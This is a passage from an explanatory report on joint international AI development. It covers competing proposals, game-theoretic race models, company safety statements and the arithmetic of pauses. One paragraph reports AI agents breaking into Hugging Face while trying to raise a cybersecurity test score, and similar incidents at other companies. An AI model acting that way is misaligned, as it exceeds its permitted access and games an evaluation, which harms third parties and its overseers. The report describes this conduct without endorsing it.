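# Joint international development of advanced AI: the case for it, the case against it, and the historical precedents

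## What is joint development of advanced AI, and what are the alternatives?

In joint development of advanced AI, several governments sponsor and oversee a single effort to build or study the most capable AI systems. The usual alternative is to leave that work to competing companies and countries. As of December 2026, no such joint project is running. The closest is a laboratory that seven European countries announced on 2 December and that should open in 2027. Many proposals exist, but they disagree on basic points, including whether the project would build anything.

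### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. Definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses a strict one, under which an AGI must also do those tasks more cheaply than people "at any level of expertise", from the average tax lawyer to the best in the country. Because nobody can say in advance exactly when a system will meet such a definition, the draft treaty attached to the paper lets a committee of experts decide. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

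A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, which passes enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at each step. The computing power this takes, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, is called compute and is usually measured in elementary arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would keep ten thousand chips busy for almost four months if each did a thousand trillion operations a second. The finished weights fit in a file. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls them "just a list of numbers" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, and a thief who copies the list can run the model without having paid for the training. Much of the argument about who should hold the weights, and how securely, starts from this risk of theft.

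A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a numerical threshold, covering general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no such threshold and goes by capability alone, because the frontier keeps moving. An inspector can check a numerical threshold, but it becomes outdated as models improve. A definition based on capability avoids this problem, though people can argue for months about whether a model has a given capability.

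An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Forethought gives the example of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year, so that a result that needed 100,000 chips in January would need only one by December. Experts dispute whether anything like this will happen, but the possibility explains why so many proposals emphasize being able to stop for a few months at the right moment.

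### How companies and governments develop AI now

A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, and Chinese laboratories follow some months behind. This is competitive development, in which each company decides what to train and when to release it, and tries to be first or at least not to fall behind. Governments mostly regulate from outside. California has an AI statute, and the European Union has its AI Act. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an American executive order of June 2026 that has the National Security Agency define a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability. None of these measures includes a public official in a company's decision to start its next training run.

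At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company joined it. "I think so," he answered, adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. His answer depended on every other company joining, and nobody has yet shown how to get them all to agree.

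### Four choices that separate the proposals

A project to develop advanced AI can include one government, a limited group of governments, or every country willing to join. Companies may also be members, or they may do the work under contract.

Members can fund a joint project out of taxes and share the findings, or they can buy shares in it and expect a return. The choice matters more for AI than for a telescope, because AI could be worth a great deal and would be expensive to develop. Forethought expects the biggest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends hold. The funding model also tends to determine who controls the project. Each member state of CERN, the European physics laboratory, has one vote, whereas Forethought would give votes in proportion to money invested.

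A joint project is exclusive if its members ban frontier development everywhere else. Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, would forbid members to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project unless the project approved. Whether to impose a ban is probably the most consequential of the four choices, because a joint project without one is just another competitor, though perhaps a responsible one, and the leading companies have no less reason to hurry than before.

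A joint project might do only safety research, meaning work on how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, without building frontier models itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a project with plenty of its own compute and engineers that would borrow models from the leading developers. The paper also warns that companies may refuse to share their most valuable property with outsiders, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from the organizations building the dangerous systems.

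Brundage lists further choices, including whether a project starts from scratch or absorbs existing companies, and in what order it does things. But the ones above are enough to classify the main alternatives.

| | Who takes part | Who pays and owns | Frontier development elsewhere | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Companies, with governments setting limits | Private investors | Legal, within those limits | Frontier models |
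| Single-country government project | One government, usually with its own companies | That country's taxpayers, perhaps alongside investors | The government can forbid it at home but not abroad | Frontier models |
| Coalition project | A limited group of countries | The members, sometimes with private money | Illegal in member countries if the project is exclusive, otherwise legal | Frontier models or safety research |
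| Worldwide project | Every country willing to join | All members | Illegal everywhere in the ambitious versions | Frontier models or safety research |

The coalition row covers very different arrangements. One is the new European laboratory, for which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission are pooling public compute and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an aim of relying less on American and Chinese providers. That aim is a reason to catch up with the leaders and has little to do with stopping anyone. The row also includes Forethought's plan for an American-led consortium with shares and a ban.

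Forethought compares a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with each of the other three options in the table. Compared with an American government project, the coalition would make it harder for any one country to end up with sole control, and pooled resources might put it further ahead of rivals. It would also make decisions more slowly and have to keep secrets among more people. Compared with regulated companies, a coalition with a monopoly could ease the race and guard its model weights better, but it would concentrate a great deal of power and probably lose some innovation. A project under the United Nations would have a better claim to speak for everyone, but Forethought thinks governments are less likely to agree to one, and a veto in the Security Council could paralyse it. However, a coalition that leaves China out could lead to a race or a conflict. Forethought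 tentatively favours the coalition and describes its note as work in progress. The note offers little evidence on how much each consideration matters, so it is best read as a list of them.

### Joint development is not the same as joint rules

Many proposals for international AI governance would set joint rules without any joint development. Countries would agree on what nobody may do and on verification, the means by which each checks that the others are complying. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects facilities but does not run a reactor programme of its own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving today's applications in use. *International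 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several more drafts, most of which would create an agency or commission to oversee developers.

Ho and colleagues make the same distinction among the jobs an international body could do. They separate researching, developing and spreading technology from rulemaking and enforcement, which include setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. One organisation could do both kinds of job, but they call for different staff and different powers. A laboratory needs engineers and much more money than an inspectorate, which instead needs the right to enter other people's data centres.

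People confuse joint projects with rules on AI development partly because the more ambitious projects need rules too. If a project is to be the only place where frontier AI is developed, someone has to enforce a ban on development elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, therefore describes two institutions: a single facility for all frontier training runs, and an agency that lets countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they accept verifiable limits on its use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise lists an American-led development partnership among its four institutions, alongside national regulation, an inspectorate, and a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rules can, however, work without a joint project.

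That asymmetry is behind the sharpest objection to joint development from people who are themselves worried about AI. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that enforcement and political will are lacking, rather than research, so governments should agree on red lines now and set up an inspectorate next. It says that the kind of joint project governments might fund, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, while the kind that would help, a pause together with a merger of the leading companies, is probably out of reach. The essay grants that the second kind would deserve support if anyone could bring it about. Its disagreement with supporters of joint development is therefore mainly about what is politically possible rather than whether an exclusive project would work.

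### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do nuclear and particle physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. Its name has since become the standard label for joint AI projects, but people use it to mean at least three different things.

Some proposals for joint development would merge the leading efforts. Brundage would pool the resources of many companies and countries in one civilian project, which would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's single training facility is a similar idea. Other proposals are for a shared safety research laboratory. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that such a laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to share what they know. A third group of proposals focuses on Europe. The Centre for Future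 Generations' *CERN for AI* aims to give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models, for the sake of growth, security and independence. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, also want a European research centre, but they insist on a treaty, exclusively public funding and one main site.

Hoos and Irgens's title is a complaint about another use of "CERN for AI". In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, described a partnership to build very large data centres as "akin to a CERN for AI", in a speech quoted by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. By October the label had shifted to a virtual institute that would help scientists use AI in their own fields, according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). Hoos and Irgens have a point, because a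 programme of chips and grants has little in common with an independent laboratory under a treaty. But the merged frontier project also differs from CERN, which does basic science and never stopped anyone from building an accelerator elsewhere. Brundage is unsure whether to keep using the term. It doesn't show which of the four choices a speaker has made, so it is worth asking.

### What "gradual" and "publicly overseen" mean in practice

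Advocates of joint projects often promise gradual development under public oversight. The project would raise the capability of its models in stages and run checks between stages, and public officials would have the power to stop the work if the checks went badly. For example, after the project trained a model and before anyone started on a larger one, testers would find out whether the model could take over a large share of AI research or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The officials would use the results to decide whether to continue.

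Companies already have voluntary safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as sets of if-then commitments, where the developer takes certain measures if a model reaches a certain threshold. Under competitive development, the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. A joint project would give at least some of those tasks to people who do not profit when a model passes. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds majority to agree on the scaling policy, which sets the rules for moving from one stage to the next. It also gives leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres.

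Proposals differ in how they would stage development. Brundage puts security first, then a plan for safety, and only then a large increase in capability, though he expects these steps to overlap. He reasons that any advance made before security was in place would probably be stolen. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no joint project. When AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties.

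A project that develops AI gradually could still move fast at first. Forethought proposes that its project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The aim is to get far enough ahead of everyone else that the project can stop later, when stopping matters most.

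## Does competition make developers less careful?

The main safety argument for joint development is that a race makes developers careless. A company can release a new model sooner if it skips some of the tests. If coming first is worth a lot, every company has a reason to test a little less than it would if it were alone, and less again once it sees its rivals doing the same, which leads to a race to the bottom. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much racing reduces safety, so several researchers have modeled it mathematically.

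### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

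A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team builds a working AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do about safety, but when µ is small, a weak team can take the lead by dropping its precautions.

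In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows how capable either of them is, choosing total safety gives each team a 50% chance of winning, no risk of disaster, and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. A win avoids disaster 99% of the time, so the team's expected payoff rises to about 0.505. The other team has the same incentive to cut its safety.

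Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain from a bit more speed equals the expected loss from the added risk. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the AI also fails more often in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(n × e), or total safety if the formula comes to 1 or more. For the two teams above, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

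The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

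In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", more teams usually mean more danger, because a team with only a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its AI unsafe. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Reducing enmity between teams either lowers the danger or leaves it unchanged.

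Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams would be safest if none of them knew anything about capabilities, including their own, which complicates the case for having rivals inspect each other. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second-place team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, so it accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

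Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams into joint projects, which reduces both the number of teams and the enmity between them. However, the only drawback of precautions in the model is that they can make a team lose the race, so a team without rivals would always choose total safety. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether a joint project would be careful, because it assumes that any lone developer would be. A real one might still hurry to please its funders, to get medicines to patients, or because it misjudged the danger. The percentages also aren't forecasts, because nobody knows µ for AI, and doubling it changes the first case in the table from 50% to zero.

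### Luck, and knowing where the others stand

In the basic model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its two states also trade safety against performance, but a lead in performance only improves the odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m = 1 and 99% of the time when m = 50.

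Races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness (m) rises, because a small cut in safety then improves the odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, which gives the one behind little reason to take risks, or that they are close, which may lead them to drop their precautions. In the case the paper plots, with fairly hostile states, secrecy becomes safer at about m = 6.

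They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built fast, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This is a good example of how ignorance can intensify a race, but it concerns how many missiles a country built, not how carelessly it built them.

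It is hard to say whether the AI race will be seen as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to treat a race as decisive when they think progress will be fast. So if the people running AI companies believe that an intelligence explosion is near and that a lead of a few months will decide the outcome, telling them that they are evenly matched could make them less careful.

### Desperate laggards and safety advances that backfire

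*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race over time between two states that gradually learn about a technology, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

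Close races are often dangerous, but falling behind can also lead a state to take more risks. If two states are hostile and the one behind still has a decent chance, it may gamble on technology it barely understands, because waiting means losing. If it caught up, it could compete with a safer version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides laboratory evidence consistent with this. Players who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from heads of state or chief executives, but if the result carries over, a coalition that pulled well ahead of a hostile and capable rival might make that rival more reckless.

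Safety research can backfire too. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. If a research discovery cuts the risk from 21% to 16%, then with the draft's other settings, the chance that the whole race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now deploy during the gap instead of waiting.

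A safety advance makes matters worse when developers had been holding back the most powerful version of their AI, and the advance is large enough to persuade them to deploy it but too small to make it safe. Once everyone is deploying that version, further safety advances help. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to run larger risks.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, considers a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how a race works. The group takes more seriously the possibility that developers cancel out a safety advance by using it to build something more powerful. This matters for joint development because, if a shared safety laboratory gave its findings to competing companies, they could use part of the benefit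 to go faster.

### Can self-interest slow a race down?

Even a selfish company should have some reason for restraint, because causing a catastrophe would destroy its own business too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause development at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

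The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense for them, and they can keep each other to a safe pace without any government. In between, they may either race or hold back, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that middle range, an agreement might be enough to move them from racing to holding back, even without much enforcement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different model to make a similar argument about countries, that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

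Restraint is harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide what they have until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This differs from the warning about too much information in the basic model because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by taking less care. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up if a rival does. If developers can respond to each other over time, the case for openness is much stronger.

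Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. Gan models three laboratories that each decide how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable while AI is taking over AI research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan gives two reasons for the difference: each laboratory wants the prize for arriving early, and each ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. The prize matters more in this scenario, where removing it first closes over 90% of the gap in risk.

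However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore assumes that companies race this hard and can't show that they do. If they do, it shows what a common rule could achieve, and that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less because its rivals slow only part of the way. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the prize first closes only 69% of the gap. The result also depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case but only 44% in the 25% case, where the danger that each laboratory ignores matters more.

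In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop racing when the danger is high, while in Gan's, laboratories keep racing when it is 75%. The results differ mainly because the rewards do. Gan's laboratories compete for a prize that depends on who arrives first, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn continuous profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether AI is a market that companies share for years or a contest that one of them wins.

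### Cooperation as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies could face a collective action problem over safety, in which they would all be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Most companies would probably prefer everyone being careful to everyone rushing, but no company wants to be the only careful one.

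Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival are both careful, 1 if both rush, 4 if it alone rushes, and 0 if it alone is careful. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If lawsuits cut the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 2, being careful is better as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If loyal customers also raise the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to one in three.

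Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, most of which appear in the example: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone is careful, they lose little by being careful when a rival is not, they gain little by being careless when a rival is careful, and they would all suffer badly if everyone rushed. Companies can also sustain cooperation more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others are doing, because a company that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. A sudden leap in AI would undermine this, since the others might never get the chance to retaliate.

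Companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. American nuclear operators inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which people generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is probably because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

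Antitrust law, which is meant to stop rivals from colluding against their customers, can also hinder cooperation on safety. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from sharing safety information or testing each other's models. An agreement to slow down together raises a more serious antitrust problem.

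### What AI companies have done and said

Companies' own policies are the clearest evidence that they condition their safeguards on their rivals' behaviour. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it. The race models would predict such clauses, but the clauses only permit the companies to lower their safeguards and do not show that either has done so.

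Developers may also be more careful if their competitors are. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Demis Hassabis gave a similarly conditional answer at Davos.

There is less evidence that developers have actually cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, when it had once given them months. People familiar with the process attributed the change to pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said automated tests had made its checks more efficient. These explanations could both be true, and outsiders would need to know what the testers missed to judge whether the shorter tests were worse.

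Executives spoke much more directly about the pressure in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', whatever other companies did. But limiting the speed of progress would need coordination across the industry. This division fits the theory well, because a company can let in inspectors without falling far behind but would lose its position if it slowed down alone.

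Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down by itself, according to a petition covered by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Over 1,100 people, including senior scientists at several companies, had signed it by then.

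Such statements come from people who know the pressure at first hand, but who also have reasons to blame it, since it is more comfortable to say that rivals forced a decision than to admit having chosen it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was ahead, and a general slowdown could protect its lead. Coxon's accusation doesn't have this problem, but it is one person's judgement.

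On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a White House accord that does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord has no penalties, and expects that its audits could reduce risk somewhat but would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before.

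### Evidence that competition can reward care

Many industries compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety. Drug companies want to reach the market first, but they still run trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that advantage is large, developers have less reason to rush.

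Customers have some reason to reward reliability in AI, since a business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will not want one that invents figures. Amodei says that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead commercially in September 2026, so its care evidently didn't ruin it. But customers may have preferred its models for other reasons, and Amodei now thinks that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough.

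Rivals can also expose each other's failures. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. A single developer would have no competitor with the skill and motive to look for such faults, so a joint project would have to create that scrutiny itself, perhaps with separate teams.

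Markets reward the kind of safety that customers can see. Someone who buys an AI system finds out quickly if it makes mistakes in a spreadsheet, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the company responsible, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. Amodei, who compares frontier models to aircraft, has asked for binding rules on them. Imposing such rules on every developer could remove some of the advantage of rushing without merging any companies.

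At least one company has paused training without waiting for the others. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh would predict for a company that suddenly saw the danger as high. But the pause came after the breach, so it wasn't a precaution against it.

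The breach does not prove that competition makes companies careless. Amodei reports that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Competition could explain this, since all these companies were competing with each other. But it may also be that nobody yet knows how to keep such agents under control, and that a company with no rivals would have made the same mistakes.

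To tell these explanations apart, researchers would want to compare the companies with a frontier developer that faced no competition, but none exists. Comparing a company with itself in earlier years doesn't solve the problem, because its models, revenue and testing methods changed along with the competition. The atomic bomb project doesn't solve it either, because fear of a German bomb drove that work. Records of what companies tested, what they skipped, and how close a rival's release was at the time would help more, but the companies hold most of them. Even a joint project would be an imperfect comparison unless it included every serious developer, because otherwise it would still have competitors.

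## What does slower development gain, and what does it cost?

If competition makes developers hurry, the main thing a joint project could give them is time. Its staff could pause between stages without worrying about being overtaken. But a delay also postpones any benefits of advanced AI, and it uses up the project's lead unless every serious rival has joined. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends a lot on when it comes and how long it lasts.

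### What people could do with more time

The most obvious use of the extra time is testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rating tasks gets slower as models improve and need longer ones, because a task that takes a person a week also takes at least a week to calibrate. Outside investigations are slow too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that her colleagues had worked for "the last few months" on a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company trains a new model every few months, such a study may describe a model the company has already replaced.

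Safety researchers could also use the time to look for ways an existing model fails, adjust it, add checks on its behaviour, and get the model to help with all of this. Governments could write laws and set up institutions, but a few months is not long for that, since parliaments often take longer to pass an ordinary bill. Forethought's one-month pause for drafting treaties is very tight, and Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A short pause mainly helps testers and researchers, unless officials have drafts ready beforehand.

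### Why a short pause may be worth more than a steady slowdown

Suppose AGI is five years away at full speed. If every developer worked a tenth more slowly, it would arrive nearly seven months later. But the extra time would be spread over the whole period, and researchers would spend most of it on models that were obsolete by the end. A seven-month pause once AGI existed would let them spend all of that time on the system they were worried about.

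The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have an AGI-ready system but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then experiment on the system itself instead of guessing which design will matter. He assumes that safety progress will be very fast for some weeks or months and fast for about another year. Once the easy problems run out, he assumes it will fall back to roughly its earlier rate and later become very slow. In most of the scenarios he models, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely.

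The windfall is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured it. The plan also requires people to recognise the critical point when they reach it, and events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt that they will. METR's team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt are among the people best placed to notice. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up in AI research, and that Greenblatt had expected one of only 15–30% during the year. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A steady slowdown doesn't need such good timing, and it suits legislatures better.

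### The arithmetic of a pause

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a rival who keeps working would multiply its time horizon by about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in twelve.

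A leader that is six months ahead has models that can do tasks 3.2 times as long as its rival's. If it stops development for three months, its lead falls to three months and the ratio to 1.8. After six months the two are level, and after twelve the rival is six months ahead. If the leader instead slowed to half speed, its lead would last a year. Bostrom thinks that whoever is ahead today leads by only "a small number of months", so a unilateral pause of even three months could use up most of the lead.

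This arithmetic assumes a constant rate, but so far the rate has changed. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as a doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forecast in the 2026 post was that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But doublings could come faster if AI takes over more of the research. The table shows the factor by which a rival's time horizon would grow at the old rate, the current rate, and a hypothetical rate twice as fast as the current one.

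| Length of the leader's pause | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

The leader loses the same number of months in every column, but each month matters more in the columns further to the right. This is a drawback of saving the pause for an intelligence explosion, when the leader would lose the most from each month of pausing.

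The other assumption is that the rival doesn't depend on the leader's results. Developers read each other's papers, study each other's products and hire each other's staff, so a leader that stops publishing and releasing models would probably slow its followers somewhat. Anthropic evidently thinks its results are useful to others. It removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

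The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of that size would change the twelve-month growth factor from 10 to between 8 and 13. The time horizons are much less certain, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction in one test, but the pause calculation doesn't use them.

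A tenfold gain is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use on their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. A rival that continued development for a year might therefore gain tenfold on METR's tests but much less on its own work.

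### The case for accelerating first

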